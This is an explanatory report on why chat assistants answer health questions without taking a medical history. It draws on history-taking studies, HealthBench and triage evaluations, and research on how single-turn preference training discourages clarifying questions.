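# Why chat assistants give medical advice without taking a history, and what changes this

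## Medical histories and how chat assistants reply to symptoms

A medical history is an account of a patient's symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and circumstances that a clinician gathers by asking questions, usually before any examination or test. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot now receive many of the complaints that people would once have taken to a clinician. These assistants run on language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. When a user describes a symptom in a sentence or two, the assistants often give advice immediately, without asking any questions.

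OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, and that over 40 million people ask about it every day. These are the company's own counts, and they include questions about insurance and billing as well as symptoms. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations happen outside clinic hours, when there may be no clinician available to ask the questions the assistant missed.

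### What a clinician asks, and why

A typical message might read, "I've had a bad headache since yesterday, what should I take?" The headache is the chief complaint, the main problem a patient reports at the start. Without more information, it could have many causes.

The clinician next asks about the symptom itself. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of an assistant that interviews its users, lists the standard questions: when the symptom began, where it is, what it feels like, how severe it is, what brings it on or eases it, and what other symptoms came with it. Onset matters because a headache that built up over an afternoon tends to have different causes from one that struck within seconds. Throbbing on one side with nausea suggests migraine, while the feeling of a tight band around the head suggests a tension headache. An associated symptom, such as a fever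 or a weak arm, can completely change what the clinician looks for.

The next questions are about the person. Someone who has had migraines for twenty years and recognises this one is in a different position from someone who never gets headaches. Medicines matter because they can cause the symptom (painkillers taken on most days of the month bring on headaches) and because they limit what else the patient can safely take. Pregnancy can also cause symptoms and limit which medicines are safe.

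While taking the history, the clinician listens for red flags, which are symptoms or facts that point to a dangerous cause and call for urgent care. The clinician then uses the history to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and to make a triage decision about how urgently and where the patient should seek care. The patient's answers can also change the treatment without changing the diagnosis. For example, a pregnant woman with a tension headache needs different advice about painkillers.

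### How often the history gives the diagnosis

Medical students hear that a careful history leads to the diagnosis 80% of the time. *A is for aphorism* traces the saying to a single British clinic, where Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) carried out the study *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*. Physicians noted the family doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter, then recorded their own after taking the history and again after examining the patient. Two months later, the researchers compared these diagnoses with the one in the case notes. The letter and history had been enough to reach that diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The physical examination helped in seven others, and laboratory tests helped in the remaining seven.

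For eight patients, the physician had almost no idea of the diagnosis after taking the history. Examination settled only two of these cases and a laboratory test settled one. The other five patients still had no definite organic diagnosis at the final review.

In 1992 a group of internists reported a similar study of another 80 outpatients, all with new or undiagnosed conditions. The history led to the final diagnosis in 61 of them, the examination in 10 and laboratory tests in 9. The internists also rated their confidence in the correct diagnosis, which rose from 7.1 out of 10 after the history to 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after the tests. So the later steps helped in ways that a count of diagnoses doesn't show, largely by ruling out other conditions. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000) reports a similar share, 77 of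 98 patients. Sandler (1979), in *Costs of unnecessary tests*, found that the history decided a smaller share, 56% of diagnoses among 630 outpatients.

The well-known 80% figure should be read with some care. In 37 of Hampton's 80 patients, the family doctor's diagnosis did not change, and that doctor may well have examined the patient before writing the letter. Hampton and colleagues also excluded 40 people referred for high blood pressure, because a measurement had already made that diagnosis. Counting all 40 as patients the history failed to diagnose, the harshest assumption, would change the result from 66 of 80 to 66 of 120, or 55%. Hampton and colleagues warned against applying their result to other settings, because their patients had fairly non-urgent complaints and physical signs may matter most in an emergency.

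A bigger gap for this report is that none of these studies compared a doctor who took a history with a doctor who answered from one sentence. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* comes closest. In that study, doctors often had the correct hypothesis at the very start, on very limited information, and the history supplied it in only 16% of cases. If that holds for typed complaints, an assistant that guesses from the chief complaint will often guess right. It will still get the remaining cases wrong, and even a correct guess about the cause may not be enough to choose the right treatment.

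### One message, several right answers

Most people who send the headache message probably have a tension headache or a migraine. Advice to take paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) or ibuprofen would be reasonable for many of them, but a single extra fact can make it wrong.

A headache that starts suddenly and peaks within about a minute, called a thunderclap headache, can be the first sign of bleeding around the brain. Someone with one needs to go to an emergency department immediately, and what they take for the pain hardly matters. A fever with a stiff neck also calls for emergency care because it may mean meningitis, an infection of the lining around the brain that can kill within hours.

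For someone taking a blood thinner, common defaults like ibuprofen and aspirin are poor choices because they add to the risk of bleeding. If the person has also hit their head recently, the headache may come from a bleed and needs urgent assessment. In pregnancy, doctors generally prefer paracetamol and avoid ibuprofen, especially in the second half. A bad headache at that stage can also be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure, and needs a same-day check.

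Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, consider nearly the same question and add liver disease, which raises doubts about common painkillers. They explain that the question is clearly worded and the model may already have all the medical knowledge it needs, but the missing fact is often one that only the patient knows. Rephrasing the question or searching more textbooks won't recover that fact, so someone has to ask the patient.

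A message like this is an underspecified description, meaning that it leaves out facts the right advice depends on. An assistant asks a clarifying question to get such a fact before it gives advice, and the habit of asking these questions is called context seeking. A vignette, by contrast, is a written case that states all the relevant findings at once, as in a medical exam. Much of the evidence that language models are good at diagnosis comes from vignettes, where someone has already taken the history.

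### What people type, and what they leave out

People's health messages to chatbots are usually short. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) filtered two large public collections of chatbot logs down to about 11,000 health conversations, a dataset called HealthChat-11K. The average user message was 24 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), usually fewer than 24 words. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing their own situation. In 55% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the assistant never received any details that message left out.

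Some users added the key fact later. One asked how to lower a laboratory value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. Paruchuri and colleagues give such examples but don't report how often key facts are missing. Their logs are also older and all in English, and people may write more guardedly when they know their chats will be in a public dataset.

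A rate is hard to get from logs because researchers can't see what the user never typed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a partial way round this. They collected the entire ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 15,555 health conversations. An AI judge, a version of Google's Gemini, scored the replies twice, first from the conversation alone and then with a profile of what the same user had disclosed in earlier conversations, such as chronic illnesses, state of mind and family situation. About one in four conversations that the judge first rated safe were rated unsafe for that user once it had the profile. Ratings of fitness advice changed a great deal, which makes sense because heavy lifting or fasting is low-risk for a healthy adult but much riskier for someone with a recent operation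 or an eating disorder.

That figure is probably the closest available to a rate, but it is rough. No clinician graded the replies, and the participants were paid volunteers from a crowdworking site. The true share could be lower, because a judge given a list of someone's vulnerabilities may see more risk than a doctor would. It could also be higher, because the profiles included only what users had typed before, so they missed any pregnancy or blood thinner that never came up.

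*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) points out that laypeople may not know which details would help explain their symptoms, whereas clinicians train in history taking and sit exams in it. Carelessness is not the main reason people leave things out. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 participants worried that their first message would miss something important. Four used the questions they remembered doctors asking them (when it began, how often, how severe) as a checklist. Mostly older participants did this, in effect taking their own histories.

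### Which requests call for a history

Many health questions need no history. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. Requests for general information, such as what high cholesterol means, made up 40.7% of them. Questions about symptoms and test results made up 10.9%, and questions about managing a condition made up 8.0%. The study had no separate category for emergencies, so these figures don't show how common they are.

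A chat assistant should answer a request for general information directly, because personal questions would only get in the way. In an emergency, such as when someone types that their father's face has drooped on one side and he can't lift his arm, it should tell them to call an ambulance before asking anything, because questions would delay help. An assistant usually does need a history before advising people on their own symptoms. This also seems to be where replies go wrong most often. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge, seeing only the conversation, rated 33–48% of symptom and condition conversations high-risk, compared with 8–12% of those seeking general information.

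It can be hard to tell from a message what the person needs, though. Someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may have felt sick since starting it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues' classifier counts such a question as general information, and they accept that this probably undercounts personal requests. About one in seven of the conversations about symptoms and conditions concerned a dependent, such as a child or an ageing parent, so the person typing may not know the answers to a clinician's questions. The headache message reads like an ordinary request for advice, but a few of the people who send it are having an emergency. A clinician would ask about onset, fever and a stiff neck to find out which.

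### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. At this stage it has no particular tendency to help anyone. It might continue the headache message with a forum reply or with three more symptoms. Developers then combine several methods of further training to turn it into an assistant.

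In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. If every example about a headache goes straight to painkillers, the model will tend to do the same. It will tend to ask when the pain started if the examples begin with that question. In preference training, raters, who may be people or other models, choose the best of two or more replies to the same message, and training moves the model towards replies of that kind. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out behaviour, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored higher. The score might come from a check against a known diagnosis, or from a second model trained to predict what raters like. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning with this second kind of score, so the two methods overlap.

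How much of a conversation the training covers also matters. History taking is multi-turn, meaning it runs over several exchanges, because a clarifying question helps only once the user has answered it. A rater who sees a single turn, which is one message and one reply, has to judge "Did the pain come on suddenly?" as a finished reply that contains no advice.

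## How often assistants ask for missing facts

The simplest way to measure context seeking is to count how many of an assistant's first replies contain a question. Sayres and colleagues did this for 112 conversations shared by participants who had brought their own health concerns to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that had no special instructions to ask anything. The first reply contained no question in 90.1% of the conversations, a clarifying question in 8.0%, and an open-ended question, such as what the user hoped to achieve, in 1.8%.

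Some of those users needed no history, because 39 of the 112 conversations weren't about the cause of a symptom. But even if all of the roughly nine conversations with a clarifying question (8.0% of 112) were among the other 73, that is still only about one in eight. The same researchers also trained and prompted a version of the model to ask such questions, and 87.7% of its first replies included one. The original model could evidently produce these questions but rarely did.

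A reply can also end in a question without asking for a missing fact. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* gives examples in which ChatGPT and Claude ended by asking whether the user would like more detail on side effects or particular studies. A count of question marks would include these offers to continue.

How often assistants ask also depends on what the user sends. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested three older models on hip X-rays from cerebral palsy care, counting only requests for clinical context such as pain or walking ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro asked for this context in 98% of its replies, and GPT-4o and Claude did in about 61%. A missing history is more obvious with an X-ray than with a typed complaint, which can look like a complete question.

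More recently, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues sent 60 patient-style messages twice to each of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and let the models answer freely (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). Of the 720 replies, 37% contained at least one direct question to the patient. Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 52% of its replies and Claude Opus in 17%.

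Newer models may ask more often, but comparing this 37% with the 10% or so in the Google study doesn't show that they do, because the messages were very different. Fraile Navarro and colleagues built theirs from written vignettes with organised histories, and every message ended by asking whether the patient needed to be seen and how soon. They also found the questions by searching for keywords, so their count may include some questions that sought no missing fact. Only 25% of the replies used explicit information-seeking phrases such as "do you have a fever?"

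### How HealthBench scores a reply

These counts don't show whether a question was needed. Someone with medical training has to judge that for each conversation. OpenAI built such judgements into HealthBench, a test of health conversations it released in May 2025. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation, describes how the test works.

The test has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. The grading criteria were written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, who produced more than 48,000, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion describes something a reply might do and has a positive point value if that would be good, or a negative one if it would be harmful or unhelpful. A second model, the grader, reads the conversation and the reply and checks each criterion separately.

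OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' grades about as closely as doctors' grades matched each other.

A reply's score is the points it earned, minus any deductions, divided by the maximum possible. A reply that does everything right scores 1, and one with enough harmful content can score below zero. HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

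To show how this works for context seeking, the table scores three possible replies to the earlier headache message, "I've had a bad headache since yesterday, what should I take?" The criteria and points are illustrative, not taken from HealthBench. The first reply recommends ibuprofen or paracetamol and lists warning signs. The second asks only whether the pain came on suddenly. The third asks the important questions and gives safe advice to follow in the meantime.

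| Criterion | Points | Advice only | One question only | Questions and interim advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the pain came on suddenly | +8 | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Asks about blood thinners and pregnancy | +5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Lists warning signs that need emergency care | +7 | +7 | 0 | +7 |
| Suggests paracetamol at the packet dose, unless the user has liver disease | +4 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
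| Recommends ibuprofen without checking that it is safe | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score (out of 24 positive points)** | | **5/24 = 0.21** | **8/24 = 0.33** | **24/24 = 1.00** |

The third reply deserves the highest score because it tells the user what to do now and asks for the facts the assistant needs. The other two are harder to rank. If the advice-only reply had left out ibuprofen, it would have scored 11/24, or 0.46, and beaten the single question. Yet many doctors would ask that question first and give the advice a minute later. A test that grades only one reply gives no credit for advice that would have come in the next.

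This may partly explain why, in the launch results, physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13 while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. Physicians take histories as part of their job, so the gap probably reflects how much a single written reply has to contain to score well. Accuracy and completeness account for 72% of the criteria, while context awareness, which includes asking for clarification, accounts for 16%.

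A grader can also miss where a reply puts its questions. Unless a criterion mentioned the order, the third reply in the example would earn full marks even if its questions came at the bottom of a long answer, where users may never respond to them. When Sayres and colleagues tested an assistant that put its questions in the middle or at the end of long replies, only one of 10 participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

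*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) proposes a five-point scale on which a reply gets a 2 if it asks several relevant questions but misses an essential one, or if it asks the essential question too late to inform the decision. The rubric would judge the asking separately from whether the user answered, so the score wouldn't show whether the question improved the advice.

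### What the scores show about asking

HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes, including context seeking (594 conversations). Inspect Evals' summary of the launch findings lists context seeking and recognising emergencies as persistent difficulties, even as models improved overall.

Some scores from the launch are available for context awareness, a category that groups individual criteria rather than whole conversations. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives values read off a chart that OpenAI had published for HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models. xAI's Grok 3 scored about 0.16 on context awareness, compared with 0.20 on completeness and 0.23 overall. A low score suggests a problem with asking questions but doesn't measure it, because context awareness also covers things like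 adjusting to the user's country or profession, and some of its criteria reward a model for not asking unnecessary questions.

Ravichandran and colleagues found a similar weakness in three assistants designed for clinicians. On 100 of the hard conversations, the assistants scored 0.78, 0.59 and 0.54 on accuracy, but 0.63, 0.35 and 0.28 on context awareness. The researchers work for Synduct, which makes the highest-scoring assistant, so the ranking needs an independent check. The gap between accuracy and context awareness is more believable, because it appears in Synduct's own product as well as its competitors'.

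A score on HealthBench's context-seeking questions may have little to do with whether an assistant asks for missing facts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on HealthBench questions. They earned 35.2% of the available points on context-seeking questions and 62.0% on emergency referrals. But the study counted only the accuracy and completeness criteria, so whether an overview asked a good question did not affect its score.

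The best recent evidence comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026), which tested five models on 861 HealthBench questions. The study counted a response as premature closure when the model gave confident or specific guidance but should have asked for clarification, expressed uncertainty, sent the user to urgent care or refused.

The models did worst on questions that physicians had judged to need more context but that contained no obvious sign of danger. They failed on an average of 81% of these, ranging from 73.2% for GPT-5.4 to 96.1% for DeepSeek R1. On questions that also lacked context but sounded urgent, the average was 19%, with a range of 5% to 36%. The models seem to respond to alarming words much more reliably than to missing facts. This is a problem for the headache message, which contains no alarming words but could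 come from someone with a bleed around the brain.

Telling the models to be careful helped only a little. When Handler and colleagues replaced their baseline prompt with one that encouraged caution, the failure rate across all 861 questions fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. Models graded the answers, although independent graders agreed well with one another.

An assistant can fail less often without asking more questions. One patient in the test described recurrent hand tremors and little else. With the baseline prompt, Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice, and its reply scored 0.08. With the cautious prompt, it briefly mentioned possible causes, recommended seeing a healthcare provider and explained when to seek emergency care, and its reply scored 0.75. Sending the patient to a clinician was safer than guessing, but the clinician still has to take the history.

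When questions already contained enough information, the models in the study asked for clarification or escalated in only about 3.5% of cases, and the cautious prompt didn't change this. It seems assistants could ask for missing facts much more often without pestering people who have already given them.

### Newer scores leave out context seeking

The published HealthBench scores for OpenAI's later models are little help in judging how often those models ask for missing facts. On HealthBench Hard, o3 scored 0.32, GPT-5 0.46, GPT-5.1 0.40 and GPT-5.2 0.42. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that OpenAI published only overall scores for the GPT-5 family, with no breakdown that includes context awareness.

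A model's overall score doesn't show how often it asks for missing facts. In Handler and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the five models (60.9%) but answered too soon on nearly three-quarters of the underspecified questions that didn't sound urgent. A model can earn most of its points for accurate and complete advice while rarely asking for the fact that would change that advice.

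Scores from different graders aren't easy to compare, either. Inspect Evals reran the test in December 2025 with a smaller grader and 250 conversations, and o3 scored 0.505 instead of the 0.60 OpenAI had reported. GPT-5.1, a newer model, scored 0.502 in the same rerun.

OpenAI has since released a successor, HealthBench Professional, but it tests how well models help clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system tested on it, the benchmark has 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. The tasks include consultations about a patient's care, documentation and medical research. A clinician who asks about a patient has usually taken the history already and knows which findings to include, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can get those findings from a layperson.

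The new test still grades a single reply. *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmark that incorporates the test, reports that the model writes the next message in the conversation and that the score is adjusted for length because longer replies can influence automated graders. The adjustment should reduce the reward for burying a question in a very long answer, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would respond to the question.

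The available results are again overall scores. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, a web page that collects results, attributes to OpenAI scores of 46.2 out of 100 for GPT-5, 45.9 for GPT-5.2 and 48.1 for GPT-5.4. It lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8. ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals, has the highest score in the company's own results, at 59. If these second-hand figures are right, OpenAI's general models improved only slightly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The scores don't show whether the models changed in how often they ask for missing facts.

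### ChatGPT Health and the one-message test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of its assistant, in January 2026. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports the company's claim that the assistant can tailor advice to a person's circumstances and that users can upload their health records. Records could replace some of the history, since they may list medicines and past illnesses. They can't show whether this morning's headache started suddenly, so the assistant would still have to ask.

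OpenAI also presents the product as able to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) quote this description and test it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one giving only the symptoms and history and the other adding findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 resulting messages, the product had to assign one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

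ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department in 33 of 64 replies (51.6%) to clear emergencies. All 64 replies were about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the product made no such errors in 128 replies.

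The prompt told the assistant to rely only on the information in the message and added, "if you would normally ask clarifying questions, still choose the best TRIAGE option". Fraile Navarro and colleagues objected that this prevented the assistant from asking questions, as a clinician would in an unclear case. Ramaswamy and colleagues had acknowledged that a forced choice doesn't capture the more conditional advice an open conversation might produce. But they considered their test easier than real use, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

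Both positions have some merit. Missing facts mattered in the study, where accuracy across the clear cases was 54.6% with symptoms and history alone and 77.9% with the added findings, although accuracy on the emergencies did not improve. A real user's message would usually contain less than either version, which supports Ramaswamy and colleagues. But a real user can answer questions, and their test gave the product no chance to ask any.

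Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format mattered by running the same 60 scenarios through six other models. With the original instructions, the models underestimated the urgency of the two emergency conditions in 17% of replies. The rate was 50% when the models received a patient-style version of the message and answered in their own words, and 21% when they received the same version but had to answer with a single letter.

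The high rate for free-text replies came partly from how the graders treated conditional advice. When ketoacidosis was described only by its symptoms, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, to get seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check them. The graders looked only at the main recommendation, so they often recorded this as advice to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. Of all the free-text replies, 60% made the urgency depend on a fact the model didn't have.

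This is good evidence that 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency in a normal conversation. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested it. Being free to ask questions also didn't improve the models' accuracy on the full set of scenarios. They scored 78.7% when they answered patient-style messages freely and 81.8% in the original format. An earlier version of the paper suggested that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn that as a general claim.

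Conditional advice also leaves the user to do part of the assistant's work. Someone without a glucose meter may not be able to use a glucose threshold. In Paruchuri and colleagues' chat logs, more than half of the conversations ended after the user's first message. A direct question is at least easier to answer, but the six models asked one in only 37% of their replies, even when they had no instruction against it.

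Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe the test that would help settle the dispute. Researchers would write the patient's answers in advance, let the assistant ask questions and receive those answers, and then score its advice.

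## How training favours an immediate answer

A common explanation for assistants that answer too soon is that developers train them on one reply at a time. A clarifying question looks like a poor reply to anyone who doesn't see the rest of the conversation. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation and mostly found support for it, but in trivia, writing, coding and emotional support rather than medicine.

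### Learning from single replies

In supervised fine-tuning, a model copies the form of its example replies as well as their medical content. If each example pairs one message with a full answer, the model learns to answer the first message in full.

Many medical training sets have this form. In *ChatDoctor* (2023), Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model from Meta, for medical conversation. According to *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Biomedicine* (2023), they used more than 100,000 real conversations between patients and physicians from two online consultation sites. The main collection, HealthCareMagic-100k, pairs a patient's query with a single reply from a doctor. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, uses the collection in the same way, requiring the model to write the doctor's response to the patient's query.

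A doctor on a consultation site may never hear from the patient again, so it makes sense to cover several possibilities in one reply. The same doctor in a clinic would probably start with questions. A model that imitates the written replies learns from doctors working under a restriction a chat assistant doesn't have. Some of those replies presumably contain questions, but each training example ends before the patient answers, so the model can't learn from it how the answer would change the advice.

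ChatDoctor is a research model from 2023, and its data can't explain how ChatGPT or Gemini behaves. The companies behind the large assistants don't publish their fine-tuning examples, but public general-purpose data show a similar pattern. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports that in UltraChat, a large set of AI-written conversations, the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.8% of samples. Fine-tuning doesn't require this pattern, and some developers have since trained medical models on whole dialogues.

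### Cases that already contain the history

Other medical training data come from exams. Google trained Med-PaLM 2, for instance, on a mixture that included MedQA and MedMCQA, two large collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Exam vignettes already include the history, so the right response is always to answer. Thousands of these cases can give a model a lot of practice at interpreting findings, but none at noticing that one is missing.

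Reinforcement learning on exam questions would strengthen the habit of answering immediately. The simplest scoring rule gives the model 1 for picking the correct option and 0 otherwise. If the model instead asks whether the patient has recently hit her head, it scores 0, even if the question is a good one, because it hasn't picked an option. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 on average, so guessing scores higher than asking unless the training lets the model receive an answer and try again.

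Developers rarely disclose how much exam-style material they use or how they score it, so it is hard to know how much this material contributes to the behaviour of current assistants. Practice with vignettes is also useful, because an assistant has to interpret the facts once it has them.

### The arithmetic of preference training

The single-turn explanation is most precise for preference training. Developers usually convert the raters' choices between replies into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors by the results of their contests. If reply A has the score s(A) and reply B has the score s(B), the probability that a rater picks A is:

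P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which rises towards 100% as A's score moves further above the other reply's. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, so that its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and applies the same formula to the assistant's probability of writing each reply.

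Suppose a direct answer to the headache message suits 60% of the people who send it, and raters score the answer 0.6. They score a clarifying question 0.4, because it may be sensible but hasn't helped anyone yet. The direct answer scores 0.2 higher, so the formula gives it a 55% chance of winning the comparison.

Now suppose the raters wait until the user has replied and the assistant has given its advice, which is then right 95% of the time. After a deduction of 0.1 for the delay, asking the question scores 0.85. That is 0.25 more than answering immediately, so raters prefer asking in 56% of comparisons.

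These margins are small, but training can turn them into large differences in behaviour. Developers usually reward the model for higher scores and penalise it for moving away from its starting behaviour. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(difference in score / β). The last row of the table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model starts by asking half the time. Like the scores, these values are illustrative.

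| | Raters judge the first reply | Raters judge after the user answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the direct answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score of the clarifying question | 0.40 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Chance that a rater picks the question | 45% | 56% |
| How often the trained model asks | 12% | 92% |

Raters who judge the first reply are right to prefer a direct answer that helps 60% of people over a question that has helped nobody, if the conversation stops there. Even if raters wait, the direct answer can still be better. If it suited 90% of senders, it would beat the question's 0.85, and the assistant should give it.

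### Experiments that looked past the first reply

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models answer immediately because their training relies on judgements of single replies, and trained models without such judgements. They used ambiguous factual questions, such as one about "football" from someone who might mean soccer or the American game. For each question, they simulated several users, each with a different answer in mind. When the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied according to what they had meant, and the model then answered each of them.

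Zhang and colleagues ranked the candidate replies by the share of users who eventually got the answer they wanted. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tied, they favoured the direct answer so that the model wouldn't learn to ask unnecessary questions. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with an existing reward model trained on over 3.8 million preferences between single replies.

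The trained models answered 1,960 questions and were scored with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers it found. Out of 100, Llama 2 scored 32.8 when trained on later outcomes and 28.3 when trained on the existing reward model's rankings. The corresponding scores were 36.5 and 30.9 for Llama 3, and 33.9 and 29.5 for Gemma.

However, both versions asked a question every time. The comparison therefore shows that training on later outcomes teaches a model to ask better questions, but not that training on single replies makes a model less likely to ask.

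Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking a question and answering. The Llama 2 version asked in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, and in 56% after further training on later outcomes. The increases were smaller for Llama 3 (40% to 57%) and Gemma (43% to 61%).

The models didn't become good at judging when to ask a clarifying question. Llama 2's decisions about when to ask matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a version that asked equally often but at random. It did better at answering directly when its answer would have been correct, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choice.

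*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to longer conversations about writing, coding and mathematics. For each candidate reply, another model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward was the average score of these imagined conversations. The score combined task success, a penalty for length and a rating of how interactive the conversation was.

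Wu and colleagues also trained a version whose reward had the same components but scored only the immediate reply. On document editing, training with rewards that also covered the next one to three turns led to better documents and more interactive conversations, with less text for the user to read and write. This is the cleanest of the comparisons, because only the number of turns covered by the reward differed. But it measured the outcomes of the conversations, not how often each version asked a question.

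One of their coding examples closely resembles the headache calculation. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied the code, including several steps the user hadn't requested, and another asked about the user's preferences first. The code scored higher when only the helpfulness of the immediate reply was measured. Both replies scored zero for task success, because the code was wrong and the question put off answering. The question scored much higher when the reward took the next two or three turns into account.

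The trained model also asked more questions on a test of ambiguous and clear questions about short texts, which was not part of its training. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama 3.1 model and 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also asked more needless questions, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%.

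### What ordinary preference training does to asking

Shaikh and colleagues measured how standard training affects the questions a model asks. They took 100 human conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and persuasion. They then had GPT-3.5 write its own message at each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken.

They then counted "grounding acts", which are messages that help two people understand each other by clarifying what someone meant, asking a follow-up question or acknowledging what was said. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one than human messages. A question such as "Did the pain come on suddenly?" would count as a follow-up, so the follow-up figures are the most relevant to history taking. In emotional support, humans asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%.

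To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. They saved ten versions during each stage and tested how closely each version's use of grounding acts matched where humans used them. Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect on the match. During DPO, the match worsened as training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three kinds of act.

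The number of questions changed less than the match did. Follow-ups fell from 20.0% of messages in the fine-tuned model to 16.0% after DPO. Clarifications rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but they were so rare that the increase may be noise. In a separate group of models trained on human preferences, DPO reduced the overall rate of grounding acts by an average of 12.1%. Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 7.0%.

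The Mistral model's preference data may explain why it answers immediately. In UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-judged comparisons, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Replies with questions may have been rejected for some other reason, but training on those comparisons would still teach the model to associate questions with rejection.

### What OpenAI's rules say about asking

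The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its assistants should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Unless those consequences would be too serious or the request is too unclear, the assistant "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help. Where possible, it should ask its questions and begin helping at the same time.

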